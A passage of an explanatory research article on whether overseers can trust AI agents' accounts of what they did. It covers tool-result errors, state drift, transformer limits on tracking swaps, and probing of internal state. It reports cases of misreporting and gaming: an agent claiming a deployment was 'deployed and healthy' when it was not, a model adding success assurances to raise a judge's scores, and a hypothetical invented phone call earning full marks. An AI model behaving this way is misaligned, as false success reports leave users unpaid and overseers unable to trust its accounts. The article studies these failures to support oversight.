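# Can overseers trust an AI agent's own account of the world it acts on?

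## What is an agent's account of the world, and where can it go wrong?

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to run commands, query databases, edit files or send messages. It sees the result of each action before it chooses the next. Companies use agents to write software, serve customers and keep records, and one task may take hundreds of steps. When the agent stops, it writes a message about what it did and what the situation is now, and people act on that message. The message may be false because the agent had the facts wrong or because it reported something other than what it had found, and the two cases look the same from the outside.

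### The agent loop

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where an LLM is a large language model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model, called the harness, combines the instructions, tool descriptions and user's request into a text called the context. The model reads the context and produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The harness runs the call and adds the output to the context, which the model then reads again in full. This repeats until the model stops requesting tools and writes a closing message to the user, such as Bolin's example, "I added the architecture.md you asked for".

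Codex keeps its requests stateless, so at step 200 the model knows only what the text it reads at that step tells it about the task. The context window limits the length of that text. When a conversation nears the limit, the harness compacts it by replacing the history with a shorter stand-in. In Codex, the stand-in includes an encrypted item that the user cannot read. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model writes a summary of its own history, and a lighter technique deletes only old tool results. Anthropic warns that aggressive compaction can lose details that turn out to matter later. In a long task, the model therefore works from a text that differs from the full record of what happened.

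### A cancelled booking

Our example is an invented airline with an agent on its customer desk. The setting comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which tests agents on simulated shoppers and air passengers. The agents can read or change the company's database only through tool calls, which the customer cannot see. The airline's rules come from the test's successor, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025). A passenger with travel insurance may cancel for a reason that the insurance covers. The cancellation tool does not check this, so the agent must. Refunds go back to the original payment methods within five to seven business days.

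A sick passenger asks an agent to cancel a 412-dollar booking. She has insurance, and she paid 300 dollars by credit card and 112 dollars with a gift card. The agent looks up the booking, calls the cancellation tool and then the refund tool, and writes, "Your booking is cancelled, and I have refunded 412 dollars to your original payment methods."

The *world state* is the set of facts that hold, which here are the status of the booking and the sums the airline has sent to each payment method. An *observation* is whatever a tool returns to the agent, and it may be partial, late or wrong. The *transcript* is the full record of the episode, including the messages, the tool calls and their results, and the agent's reasoning if the operator keeps it. The *belief state* is the agent's working estimate of the world state, whether written down or present only in the model's computation. "Belief"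 here implies nothing about consciousness. The *account* is what the agent tells others about the world state and its own work. The sentence to the passenger describes both the booking and an action the agent took.

### The formal picture

Researchers usually model this situation as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which the environment has a hidden state $s_t$ at each step. The agent takes an action $a_t$, a transition function $T$ governs how the state changes, and an observation function $Z$ governs what the agent then sees. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) applies the model to tool-using agents. There, the hidden state includes database contents and the user's preferences,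 and the observations are the user's messages and the tools' output.

By step $t$ the agent has a history $h_t = (u, o_1, a_1, o_2, \dots, o_t)$, where $u$ is the instruction. Its belief is a probability for every state the world might be in:

$$b_t(s) = P(s_t = s \mid h_t)$$

*Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that this belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that an agent that holds it can discard the history and still choose as well as before. The agent can also update the belief step by step.

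$$b_{t+1}(s') \propto Z(o_{t+1} \mid s', a_t) \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a_t)\, b_t(s)$$

The sum predicts what the action did, and the factor $Z$ corrects that prediction using what came back. A tool's reply can change the agent's belief very little, as a made-up example shows. Suppose one refund request in twenty never registers with the payment service, so the agent should start with a 5% chance of "no refund". The tool answers "accepted" to 99% of the requests that register and 60% of those that don't, because it acknowledges receipt before doing any work. After "accepted", the chance of no refund is 0.05 × 0.60 / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.99), or about 3%. Suppose the agent then queries the payment records, which are right 99% of the time whether or not the refund exists, and whose errors are independent of the tool's. If the records show the refund, the chance that there is none drops to about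 0.03%. A new query made after an action to check the resulting state is a *fresh read*.

Most agents never write such a belief down. Wang and colleagues describe the common practice, based on a method named ReAct, in which the harness appends every action and observation to the history and the model infers the state of the world afresh whenever it picks an action. *PABU* (2026) describes standard agents the same way, with a growing text prompt in place of a belief. The belief is a function of the history, so in principle nothing is lost. But the model has to redo the inference at every step from a text that mixes old facts with new ones, and a transformer (the kind of network behind these models) can do only a limited amount of that work in one pass. Luo and colleagues point to the same difficulty, that having the evidence does not ensure a coherent estimate of the present. They have their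 agent keep a written belief and check that it contradicts neither itself nor the observations. A belief that lists a microwave as both open and closed fails the first check, but a belief that passes it can still be wrong about whether the microwave is open.

The overseer of an ordinary agent has no such document. They can inspect the transcript and the account, but they have to infer the agent's belief from its actions, its answers to questions or the activity inside its network.

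### Four ways to the same false sentence

Suppose the passenger got 300 dollars back on her credit card and nothing on her gift card, but read that the agent had refunded 412 dollars. At least four things could have gone wrong.

**The observation misstates the world.** The refund tool returned "refunded: 412.00". The gift-card service was down, and the wrapper, the code that translates between the agent and the payment services, filled in the amount requested instead of the amount paid. It would be hard to say which component failed, since each payment service has a correct record of its own part. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a library of scientific tools, treats such failures as a property of the whole chain from agent through wrapper to tool. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tampered with tool results on purpose.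 In one example, a database query returned only half its rows. The agent added them up and reported total revenue "across all rows" of 32,000 dollars, when the right figure was 48,750. The paper's term for accepting faulty data on first contact is silent ingestion.

To find the airline's error, someone has to look up the gift card without using the faulty wrapper. Reading the transcript won't reveal the error, because the transcript contains the same wrong figure as the agent's account.

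**The agent forms a false belief from accurate observations.** This time the tool accurately reported that 300 dollars had gone to the card and that the gift card was held for manual review, but the agent's next line of reasoning treated the refund as finished. Wang and colleagues study the same error in a text simulation of household chores, where an agent sees a knife on a table and then goes looking for one. In such cases, they measured how strongly the model favoured "yes" or "no" on a question about the overlooked fact at three points. Before acting, the agents favoured neither answer. After they acted, but before any result came back, they strongly favoured the wrong one, and the result then changed this only a little. The agents succeeded more often when the researchers added a true description of the situation to the history. This suggests that false beliefs were limiting their success,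 though a plain description also spares the agent the work of extracting the fact for itself.

In the airline case, the transcript already contains the evidence. An overseer can check the agent's account by comparing the tool's reply with the agent's reasoning, or with its answer to a direct question about the gift card. Having the agent call the tool again might only return the same text it has already passed over.

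**The belief goes out of date.** The agent correctly believed that both payments had gone through. Ten minutes later, the gift-card service reversed its payment because the card had expired. If a notice of the reversal reached the context and the agent still reported the earlier figure, this is *state drift*, which *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) defines as acting on a stale or incomplete version of a fact even though the current version is in the context. Better search through the history does not fix this, because the current version is already in the context. An overseer can detect state drift by finding the latest value in the transcript and comparing it with the value the agent used.

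If no notice arrived, the transcript is again useless, and only a fresh read at the time of writing will reveal the reversal. The world can change without an agent's knowledge in many ordinary ways. In the telephone-support part of Barres and colleagues' test, the customer can also act, for instance by switching a phone's airplane mode on or off. The written policy there requires a fresh read before the agent tells a customer that a bill is paid, because the agent must first see that the bill's status is "paid".

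**The agent's account departs from its belief or from the transcript.** For example, the tool reports that the gift card is on hold, and the agent notes the hold in its reasoning but leaves it out of its message to the passenger. Or the agent adds "I have checked your gift-card balance" when the transcript shows no such check. The second fault is an *overclaim*, a claim of work that the transcript shows the agent did not do. A *false success* is a claim that the task is complete when the world state shows that it is not, and any of the four routes can produce one.

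Comparing each claim with the transcript will catch an overclaim, but it will not always settle whether the agent misreported. Imagine that a compaction summary wrongly listed the balance check as done, and the agent repeated it. The claim contradicts the transcript but matches what the agent believed, so it is an honest error. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which the agent's belief is unclear. An agent sent off a repair to a program and reported the live version "deployed and healthy", but the health check behind this claim named an older version, and the new one had not yet started. The agent may have misread the result, or read it correctly and written something else. The record shows that the claim was wrong, but not why the agent made it. To call it misreporting, an overseer would need separate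 evidence of what the agent believed.

Only some of these cases are *silent divergences*, gaps between belief state and world state that produce no error message or other visible sign. The wrapper's false figure and the unannounced reversal both cause silent divergences. The overlooked hold does not, because the word "hold" appears in the transcript, and the message that left out a known hold involves no wrong belief. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) produces silent divergences deliberately. The tool call succeeds and the underlying data stay intact, but the correctly formatted reply has a changed number or a missing list item. Kraishan interprets the results to mean that agents respond to error messages more than to the content of what a tool returns. If so, an agent's failure to report a problem is weak evidence that its picture of the world is right.

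### Why overseers rely on the account

Overseers don't have time to run every check on every claim. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents at work and found that they rarely watched an agent while it ran. They reviewed its work afterwards, often by skimming its plan, test results or summary of changes. "I don't read through every single thing it does," one said. Another read and approved every line of code in serious projects, though reading the finished code is not the same as following the agent's steps. Most of the developers worked at one large company and gave their agents small tasks, which made it less risky not to watch. Watching matters more on longer tasks but also takes more work. The airline passenger sees only the messages, so she can't choose to watch.

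Other machines read the account too. Bolin explains that Codex includes each closing message in the text for the next turn. So if the passenger writes back to ask where her 112 dollars are, the model will answer from a context that already contains "I have refunded 412 dollars". Agents that resume work after their context has been cleared start from their own notes. When a lead agent hands out parts of a job, each helper may work through tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and return a summary of one or two thousand. The lead agent uses that summary as its observation, so an error in it gives the lead agent a false picture of the world.

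Graders, human or automatic, also matter because their scores decide which agents look good and which behaviour training reinforces. Yang and colleagues warn that a grader who credits stated success rewards agents for reporting success instead of for doing the work. They cite Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model that had to predict the output of tools learned to add assurances of success to its predictions. The judge's scores rose, although the predictions were no more accurate.

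Yao and colleagues avoid much of this by comparing the final database with the one a correct agent would have left. If the two differ, the agent fails, whatever it says. The researchers also check that its messages contain certain required facts, such as a sum the customer asked for, but not that everything else in them is true. An agent that refunded all 412 dollars and then invented a phone call to the gift-card company could therefore get full marks.

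## What can a transformer work out about a changing state?

An agent that has made 200 changes to a folder may have no up-to-date listing of that folder in its context. It has a record of the changes, and the model has to work out from them what the folder now contains. Researchers call this *state tracking*, which means computing the current state from a starting state and a sequence of updates. If $x$ is the starting state and $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_n$ are the updates, the answer is

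$$(\delta_n \circ \cdots \circ \delta_1)(x)$$

The symbol $\circ$ means "after", so the first update acts first. A transformer can easily work out the result of some kinds of update. For other kinds, it probably can't do so once the list of updates is long enough, if it has only a single forward pass, which is one run of the network over its input that yields one next token.

### Swaps and overwrites

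Suppose a folder has five files, numbered 1 to 5, with the contents A to E in that order. An agent swaps the contents of files 1 and 2, then those of files 2 and 3.

| Update | File 1 | File 2 | File 3 | File 4 | File 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | B | C | D | E |
| Swap 1 and 2 | B | A | C | D | E |
| Swap 2 and 3 | B | C | A | D | E |

If the agent makes the same two swaps in reverse order, the folder ends up as C, A, B, D, E. File 1 holds C instead of B, so the order matters.

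After a long list of swaps, what file 1 holds depends on more than the last swap that involved it. If that swap was with file 4, file 1 now holds whatever file 4 held, which depends on an earlier swap between file 4 and another file. The five contents have 120 possible arrangements, and changing one early swap can change the final arrangement.

An overwrite is much simpler to track. If an agent sets an order's status to "paid", then "packed", then "shipped", the model only needs the last write. The status of the airline booking in the first section works like this. Running totals are also fairly easy, because every addition counts but the order doesn't matter. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) gives the example of a light switch, whose state depends only on whether the number of flips is odd or even.

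Agents sometimes have to track swaps, for instance when they rename files through a temporary name, exchange two passengers' seats or run code that reassigns variables. Merrill and colleagues show that the five-object problem can be posed as a Python program, a story where people trade coins, or a chess game. Their proof for chess needs a notation that gives only each move's starting and ending squares. They note that standard notation, which also identifies the piece, may be easier to follow. An agent's records may likewise be easier to follow if they give the result of each swap. A reader of "swapped 1 and 2" has to work out the result, while "file 1 now holds B, file 2 now holds A" is a pair of overwrites.

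### What a fixed number of layers can compute

A transformer passes its input through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets all positions in the text collect information from earlier positions at the same time, and then a small network called an MLP processes each position separately. A longer text adds positions but no layers. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) point out in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a model with as few as six layers can have a context of thousands of tokens.

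Complexity theorists study this kind of computation with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. The depth of a circuit is the longest chain of gates between input and output, and its size is the number of gates. Two classes of problem matter here:

- **TC0** contains the problems that circuits can solve with a depth that stays constant as the input grows, and a size that grows at most polynomially. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and threshold gates, which output 1 when at least $k$ of their inputs are 1. A gate may take any number of inputs.
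- **NC1** contains the problems that circuits of polynomial size can solve with a depth that grows as the logarithm of the input's length, using gates with at most two inputs.

Everything in TC0 is also in NC1, because a shallow tree of two-input gates can do the same counting as a threshold gate. Most complexity theorists believe NC1 is larger.

In the 1980s David Barrington proved that composing permutations, or rearrangements, of five objects is NC1-complete. The problem is in NC1, and a very simple translation turns any other problem in NC1 into a list of such rearrangements. The proof builds logical operations out of rearrangements. Doing $P$, doing $Q$, undoing $P$ and then undoing $Q$ changes nothing if either $P$ or $Q$ leaves everything in place. If both move things and their order matters, the sequence leaves some objects moved. It therefore computes AND, with "something moved"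 standing for true.

With five objects, we can choose $P$ and $Q$ so that each moves all five objects around in one cycle and the leftover does too. The leftover can then serve as an input to the next AND. Each AND makes the list at most four times as long, so a circuit of depth $d$ becomes a list of at most about $4^d$ moves, which is polynomial when $d$ grows logarithmically. The construction fails with four objects because nothing is ever left over after three levels of nesting. Mathematicians call a group of permutations *solvable* when enough levels of nesting always leave nothing over, and five is the smallest number of objects whose full group of permutations is not solvable.

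The argument about transformers then has four steps.

1. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited precision can only solve problems in TC0. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved this in 2023. Each layer adds, multiplies and compares many numbers, which a threshold circuit of constant depth can do, and a fixed stack of such circuits still has constant depth. "Limited precision" means that each number has a length in bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length.
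2. Tracking five files through a list of swaps is NC1-complete.
3. If such a transformer could do this for lists of every length, TC0 would contain an NC1-complete problem and therefore all of NC1. The two classes would be the same.
4. So if TC0 and NC1 differ, no such transformer exists.

The condition "of every length" matters because, as Liu and colleagues note, a shallow network could give the right answers for any single length by memorising them. But five files allow ten different swaps, so there are $10^{20}$ possible lists of 20 swaps, and a network that memorised them all would be impractically wide. The theorem rules out a constant depth when the width grows only polynomially with the length. We cannot tell from it at which length a particular model will start to fail, or how often it will fail there.

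### Has anyone proved that the classes differ?

The argument depends on TC0 ≠ NC1, which nobody seems to have proved yet. In 2024 Merrill and colleagues wrote that no problem solvable in polynomial time was known for certain to lie outside TC0. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) still call TC0 ≠ NC1 a conjecture.

AI systems proved many results in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science that OpenAI had released by 7 October. They include the Unique Games Conjecture and a proof that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory, but none is about TC0 and NC1.

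In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The theorem is about circuits that add and multiply polynomials. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that these circuits could be much weaker than ordinary ones, and that the proof gives no technique for separating traditional classes such as P and NP.

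Another result from that week comes closer. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that OpenAI's paper on matrix multiplication also contains a new lower bound for ordinary Boolean circuits. Under this bound, circuits that check whether all the items in a list are different must grow faster than the list. But a constant-depth circuit can do this check by comparing every pair at once, so the problem is already in TC0, and a bound for it cannot separate TC0 from NC1.

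Experts disagree about how soon major complexity classes will be proved distinct. Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". Soon after, Fortnow wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the field has no good approaches to P versus NP and that he does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. A proof of P ≠ NP would not by itself separate TC0 from NC1, since both lie inside P, though its methods might help.

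If the two classes turned out to be equal, theory would no longer rule out a shallow transformer that tracks swaps, but such a transformer might still need to be far too wide to build. The measured failures of trained models, described below, would also remain.

### Shortcuts

Liu and colleagues asked how shallow a transformer can be and still track a state correctly. They model the changing world as a semiautomaton, which has a finite set of states $Q$ and a rule that gives each state from the previous one and the latest input:

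$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t)$$

A transformer could apply a semiautomaton's update rule one step at a time, with one layer per update, but 1,000 updates would then take 1,000 layers. "Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" calls a network a *shortcut* if it gives the same answers with a depth that grows more slowly than the number of updates $T$. The paper proves that every semiautomaton has a shortcut of reasonable width whose depth grows only as $\log T$.

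The shortcut combines the updates with each other before applying them. Suppose the agent made eight swaps. In the first round, the network merges swaps 1 and 2 into a single rearrangement, and does the same with 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and 7 and 8. In the second round it merges these four rearrangements into two, and in the third it merges those two into one, which it applies to the starting arrangement. This works because composition is associative, meaning that the grouping makes no difference as long as the order stays the same. Merging 1,000 updates takes ten rounds, and merging a million takes twenty.

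Twenty rounds is few for a large language model with dozens of layers, so the theorems don't rule out a deep model tracking swaps over quite long texts in one pass. In Liu and colleagues' construction, however, a longer input needs a deeper network with different weights. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved that a single block of layers is enough if the model repeats it a number of times that grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Standard transformers don't add repeats when the context gets longer.

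Liu and colleagues show that a transformer can track any solvable semiautomaton with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. Their proof uses the Krohn–Rhodes theorem to break the semiautomaton down into counters that wrap around and memory cells that can be reset. One transformer layer can handle either part. For a counter, attention adds up the inputs and the MLP takes the remainder. For a memory cell, attention finds the most recent write. The light switch therefore needs one layer, and so does a booking status that each update overwrites. A robot that moves left or right along a corridor with a wall at each end needs two layers, however long the corridor is and however many moves the robot makes.

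These examples need unusually little depth and width. For solvable semiautomata in general, the depth guaranteed to be enough grows slightly faster than the square of the number of states, and the width can grow faster than exponentially, so even a constant-depth shortcut may be too large for any real model. Swaps of five files are not solvable, so they have no constant-depth shortcut unless TC0 = NC1.

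The researchers also found that shallow transformers learned shortcuts through ordinary training on a wide range of semiautomata. But these shortcuts did badly on sequences unlike the training data, including sequences of new lengths. With limited supervision, the transformers also did worse than recurrent networks, which update a stored state one token at a time.

### Writing the state down

A model can also get around the depth limit by writing out intermediate results and reading them back, which is called chain of thought. After the first swap in the example, it writes "B A C D E". It then reads that line and the second swap, and writes "B C A D E". Each pass has to do at most one update, and the total sequential computation grows with the number of tokens.

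The length of a chain of thought grows in proportion to the number of updates. With five files and one token for each file's contents, writing out all five after each of 200 swaps takes at least 1,000 tokens, each of which needs its own forward pass. An immediate answer would take one pass. For a folder of 10,000 files, the same method would take two million tokens. Writing only what changed takes far fewer, at two entries per swap. The swaps then become overwrites, because a later pass only has to find a file's latest entry.

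Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can simulate any finite automaton if it writes a number of intermediate tokens proportional to the input's length, and that a logarithmic number adds little to what it can do without them. The tokens also have to contain something useful. *Olmo Hybrid* describes earlier work on padding, in which researchers append blank tokens to the input. With polynomially many blanks, transformers of fixed depth can solve exactly the problems in TC0. The blanks give the network more room to compute in parallel, but no intermediate result to build on. An agent that writes "Now I'll do the next swap" 200 times has the same problem, because it never records where anything is.

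### What trained models learn

Training may not find suitable weights even when a proof shows that they exist. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) measured how much data it takes to learn a simple state-tracking task, adding up numbers with a total that wraps around at $m$. The order of the numbers doesn't matter, so in theory the task is easy for a transformer. The researchers trained six-layer transformers and several kinds of recurrent network from scratch, in more than 200,000 runs. For each set-up, they looked for the smallest training set with which at least one of 15 runs learned the task.

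The format of the training examples mattered a great deal. With $m = 5$ and up to 20 numbers, transformers needed about 1,700 examples if they read all the numbers first and then wrote out the partial sums one by one, but two million if they had to give each partial sum at the position of the corresponding number. In the second format, the model cannot reread its earlier sums, so it has to compute each sum in a single pass. When the training examples gave only the final total, the transformers failed on all but the smallest problems, while the recurrent networks learned larger problems from far fewer examples.

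Ebrahimi and colleagues then tested whether training on sequences of one length helped with other lengths. It helped the recurrent networks, but it helped the transformers very little and sometimes made them worse. The researchers conclude that transformers learn a separate solution for each length. The more a model's learning carried over between lengths, the better it did on sequences longer than any in its training data.

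These were small networks that learned a single arithmetic task, so the numbers don't carry over to large language models. But the finding is a reason to be cautious about the common hope that a model trained on many short tasks will handle long ones because the steps are the same. If the model's solution depends on the task's length, success at 20 steps is weak evidence of success at 200.

In *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026) used the five-object problem. They trained small models on lists of 2 to 10 swaps and tested them on longer lists. Some models were ordinary transformers with a fixed number of layers. Others were recurrent transformers, which applied the same block of layers once for each swap in the list. An answer counted as right only if the model placed all five objects correctly.

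| Model | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed depth, 7 layers | 28.1% | 0.0% |
| Fixed depth, 12 wider layers | 38.1% | 0.0% |
| Recurrent, one layer repeated | 90.6% | 4.6% |
| Recurrent, four wider layers repeated | 99.4% | 35.1% |

The seven-layer model and the smaller recurrent model both scored 100% on new lists of 2 to 10 swaps, so a test limited to the training range would have shown no difference between them. Recurrence extends the range of list lengths a model can handle, but on lists of 40 to 80 swaps even the best recurrent models scored close to chance.

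Jung and colleagues got these results by giving the models each swap as a single token. When they spelled out each swap in several tokens, such as "Entity_0 and Entity_3 swapped balls", the smaller recurrent model could still learn the training range, but it got only 0.3% of lists of 11 to 19 swaps right. An agent's tool results look more like these sentences than like single tokens.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PAR*, got much further by also training the model on the intermediate states. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter language model, and made it run its eight middle layers in a loop. They trained the first loop to give the state after one move, the second after two, and so on. After each loop, they rescaled the model's internal numbers to keep their overall size from drifting. Trained on sequences of at most 32 moves, the model got the whole arrangement right for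 95.5% of 512-move sequences, averaged over six runs.

In a related test, the model could handle sequences 16 times as long as those in training, but less than 2.2 times as long without the rescaling. The model also had to stop at the right moment, because its answer got worse within a few loops of the last move, so the researchers trained it to signal when it had finished. Results from larger versions of the model varied a lot between runs. A version with seven billion parameters averaged 81% on sequences 16 times the training length, with a standard deviation of 33 points over three runs.

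In the same paper, the researchers trained the half-billion-parameter model to write out every intermediate state as a chain of thought. It was perfect on sequences within the training range, but at 256 and 512 moves it got 0.8% right, about the rate expected from guessing among 120 arrangements. In theory, writing down the state should have let it continue indefinitely, but it had not learned a procedure that worked at those lengths. A larger model with broader training may do better, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

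### Recurrent and hybrid models

A recurrent neural network (RNN) keeps an internal state of fixed size and updates it at every token. Its sequential computation therefore grows with the text, and in Merrill and colleagues' 2024 experiments a single recurrent layer learned to compose permutations. But classical RNNs are slow to train, because each update needs the result of the one before, and they cannot fit everything from a long text into their state. A transformer keeps the whole text available and can look things up in it.

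State-space models are a newer kind of recurrent network that can process a whole training text in parallel, which makes training fast. In *The Illusion of State*, Merrill and colleagues proved that two well-known designs, S4 and Mamba, are also confined to TC0. These models update their state by multiplying it by a matrix. To compose permutations, they need a matrix that depends on the token and mixes the state's entries with each other (again assuming that TC0 ≠ NC1).

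*Olmo Hybrid* includes a small example of what this takes. Its recurrent layers are of a type called Gated DeltaNet, whose update contains the matrix $I - c\,kk^\top$. Here $k$ is a vector of length 1 that depends on the current token, $I$ is the matrix that changes nothing, and $c$ sets the strength of the update. For two stored values and $k = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, two settings of $c$ give

$$c=1:\ \tfrac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad c=2:\ \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

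The matrix on the left replaces both values with their average, which erases the difference between them. The matrix on the right swaps them. The original Gated DeltaNet keeps $c$ below 1, and the version in Olmo Hybrid lets it go up to 2. According to Merrill and colleagues, the hybrid models Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 use the original. *M²RNN* (Mishra, Tan et al., 2026) cites a proof that models restricted in this way can't even track a light switch with their recurrent layers. So a model isn't necessarily good at state tracking just because its developer calls it a hybrid.

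Olmo Hybrid has seven billion parameters and one attention layer after every three recurrent layers. Its developers prove that a hybrid can solve problems that neither kind of layer can solve alone. In their example, a program stores a long list of bits and has five variables that point to places in the list. It swaps the variables many times, then looks up the bit that the first one points to. A pure transformer cannot follow enough swaps and a pure recurrent network cannot remember a long enough list, but a hybrid can do both. When the researchers trained small models on this problem, the hybrid stayed accurate as the number of bits and swaps grew.

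The developers also compared Olmo Hybrid with Olmo 3, a very similar transformer. The hybrid reached the same score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens. On RULER, a test of long-context abilities, the hybrid scored 76.9 and Olmo 3 scored 70.9 at about 64,000 tokens when both used the same method for extending their context. With a different method, the hybrid scored 85.0. Neither benchmark tests whether an agent knows what state it has left a database in.

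Mishra and colleagues go back to a non-linear recurrent update, like those in older RNNs, but with a much larger state. Their network perfectly tracked permutations of three objects at lengths it had not seen in training. Permutations of three objects are solvable, so this problem is easier than the one with five files. The new layers are slow to train because they cannot process a text in parallel, so the researchers also tried using just one in an existing hybrid, which improved the hybrid's scores on language and long-context tests.

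### Agents that write between steps

The impossibility theorem applies to a single forward pass. An agent runs thousands of passes in a long session and writes a token in each one, so the theorem does not imply that the agent must lose track of a folder after 200 changes. If it writes down the result of each change, each pass only has to make a small update. It can also list the folder again, so that it reads the current state from the tool's reply instead of having to work it out from the earlier changes.

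The limit does apply when a model has to work out the state all at once. Suppose a helper agent hands over a log of 200 swaps, and an overseer asks for only the number of the file that now holds the configuration. If the model answers immediately, it must combine all the swaps in one pass. It may do better on the same question if it can first work through the log in writing. An overseer who allows only a one-word answer is therefore testing less than the agent can do.

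Complexity theory also doesn't explain the agents' errors described in the first section. When an agent overlooks the hold on a gift card, or uses an old figure although the new one is in its context, it fails at a lookup, and a single attention layer can in principle find the latest value of a fact. Since the architecture allows the right answer, the explanation has to come from what models learn to do with their context.

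Writing the state down is also risky, because later passes build on what the agent has written. If an agent records the wrong order status, the next status update replaces the error. But if it records that file 1 holds C when it holds B, later swaps only move the error, and the agent's listing of the folder stays wrong until it reads the files again.

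## Do trained models keep a running picture of the world?

A language model reading a long transcript could update a picture of the world after every event, so that its internal numbers always contain the current state. Or it could wait for a question and then gather the relevant events. Both methods can give the same answers, but only the first gives an overseer a picture to inspect before anyone asks a question. Researchers have looked for such pictures inside trained models and found them in some tasks but not in others.

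### How researchers look inside a model

As a transformer processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers are the model's *activations*. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that predicts a fact from them. To find out whether a model represents the fact that file 1 holds A, a researcher runs the model on many texts, records its activations $h$ at one layer and one token, and labels each recording with whether the fact was true. The probe then learns a list of weights $w$ and a constant $c$, while the model itself stays unchanged:

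$$p(\text{file 1 holds A}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + c)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the probe does well on new texts, the fact is *decodable* from the activations.

Researchers keep probes simple because a powerful probe could read a list of swaps from the activations and work out the contents of file 1 itself, even if the model hadn't. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) checked for this in games with hidden information by training a predictor of the same simple kind directly on the information in the prompt. For facts that take real inference, such as the opponent's type, this predictor stayed near chance while the probes did much better, so the models must have done some of the inference.

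Easy cases can also inflate a probe's score. If most objects never appear in a story, a probe that always outputs "not there" will usually be right. According to *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026), most of the accuracy in an influential 2021 probing study came from trivial cases.

Even a good probe score doesn't show that the model uses the fact. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer reads. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), Tiwari, Davis and colleagues studied a probe that detects truth in Gemma-2-9B. They split the model's activations into about 16,000 features. Of the 100 features with the most weight in the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 that most affected the model's answer. Removing features that ranked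 high on both lists flipped the answer in 13% to 27% of cases, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped it in about 6%.

*Activation patching* directly tests whether a model uses the information in its activations. A researcher runs the model on two texts that differ in one detail, such as the first in a list of swaps. They then rerun the second text, replacing some of its activations with those from the first. If the model now gives the answer that fits the first text, the copied activations contained information that the model used.

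### Two ways to compose rearrangements

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) applied both methods to the swapping problem from the previous section. They mostly used Pythia-160M, a small language model, and trained it to give the arrangement of three or five objects after each of 100 rearrangements. Depending on the training run, the model learned one of two algorithms.

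One is an *associative scan*, which resembles the merging shortcut Liu and colleagues had described in theory. Suppose files 1 to 5 contain A, B, C, D and E, and an agent swaps the contents of files 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 3 and 4, then 4 and 5.

1. A layer merges the first two swaps. Together they send the contents of file 1 to file 3, and move the contents of files 2 and 3 down by one.
2. The same layer merges the last two swaps, which send the contents of file 3 to file 5 and move those of files 4 and 5 down by one.
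3. The next layer merges the two results. A goes from file 1 to file 3 and on to file 5, and everything else moves down by one, which gives B, C, D, E, A.

The model also outputs the arrangement after three swaps, because it was trained to output one after every swap. But it computes that arrangement in a separate merge and doesn't use it to compute the arrangement after four. Until the last merge, the activations represent how a run of consecutive swaps would change any arrangement, rather than where the files are now.

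The other algorithm starts with a shortcut based on *parity*. Every arrangement of the files takes either an even or an odd number of swaps to reach from the start, never both. Four swaps therefore lead to an even arrangement, which rules out 60 of the 120 possibilities. Parity works like the light switch in the previous section, so the model can find it in its early layers. It then uses a scan to pick B, C, D, E, A from the remaining 60 arrangements.

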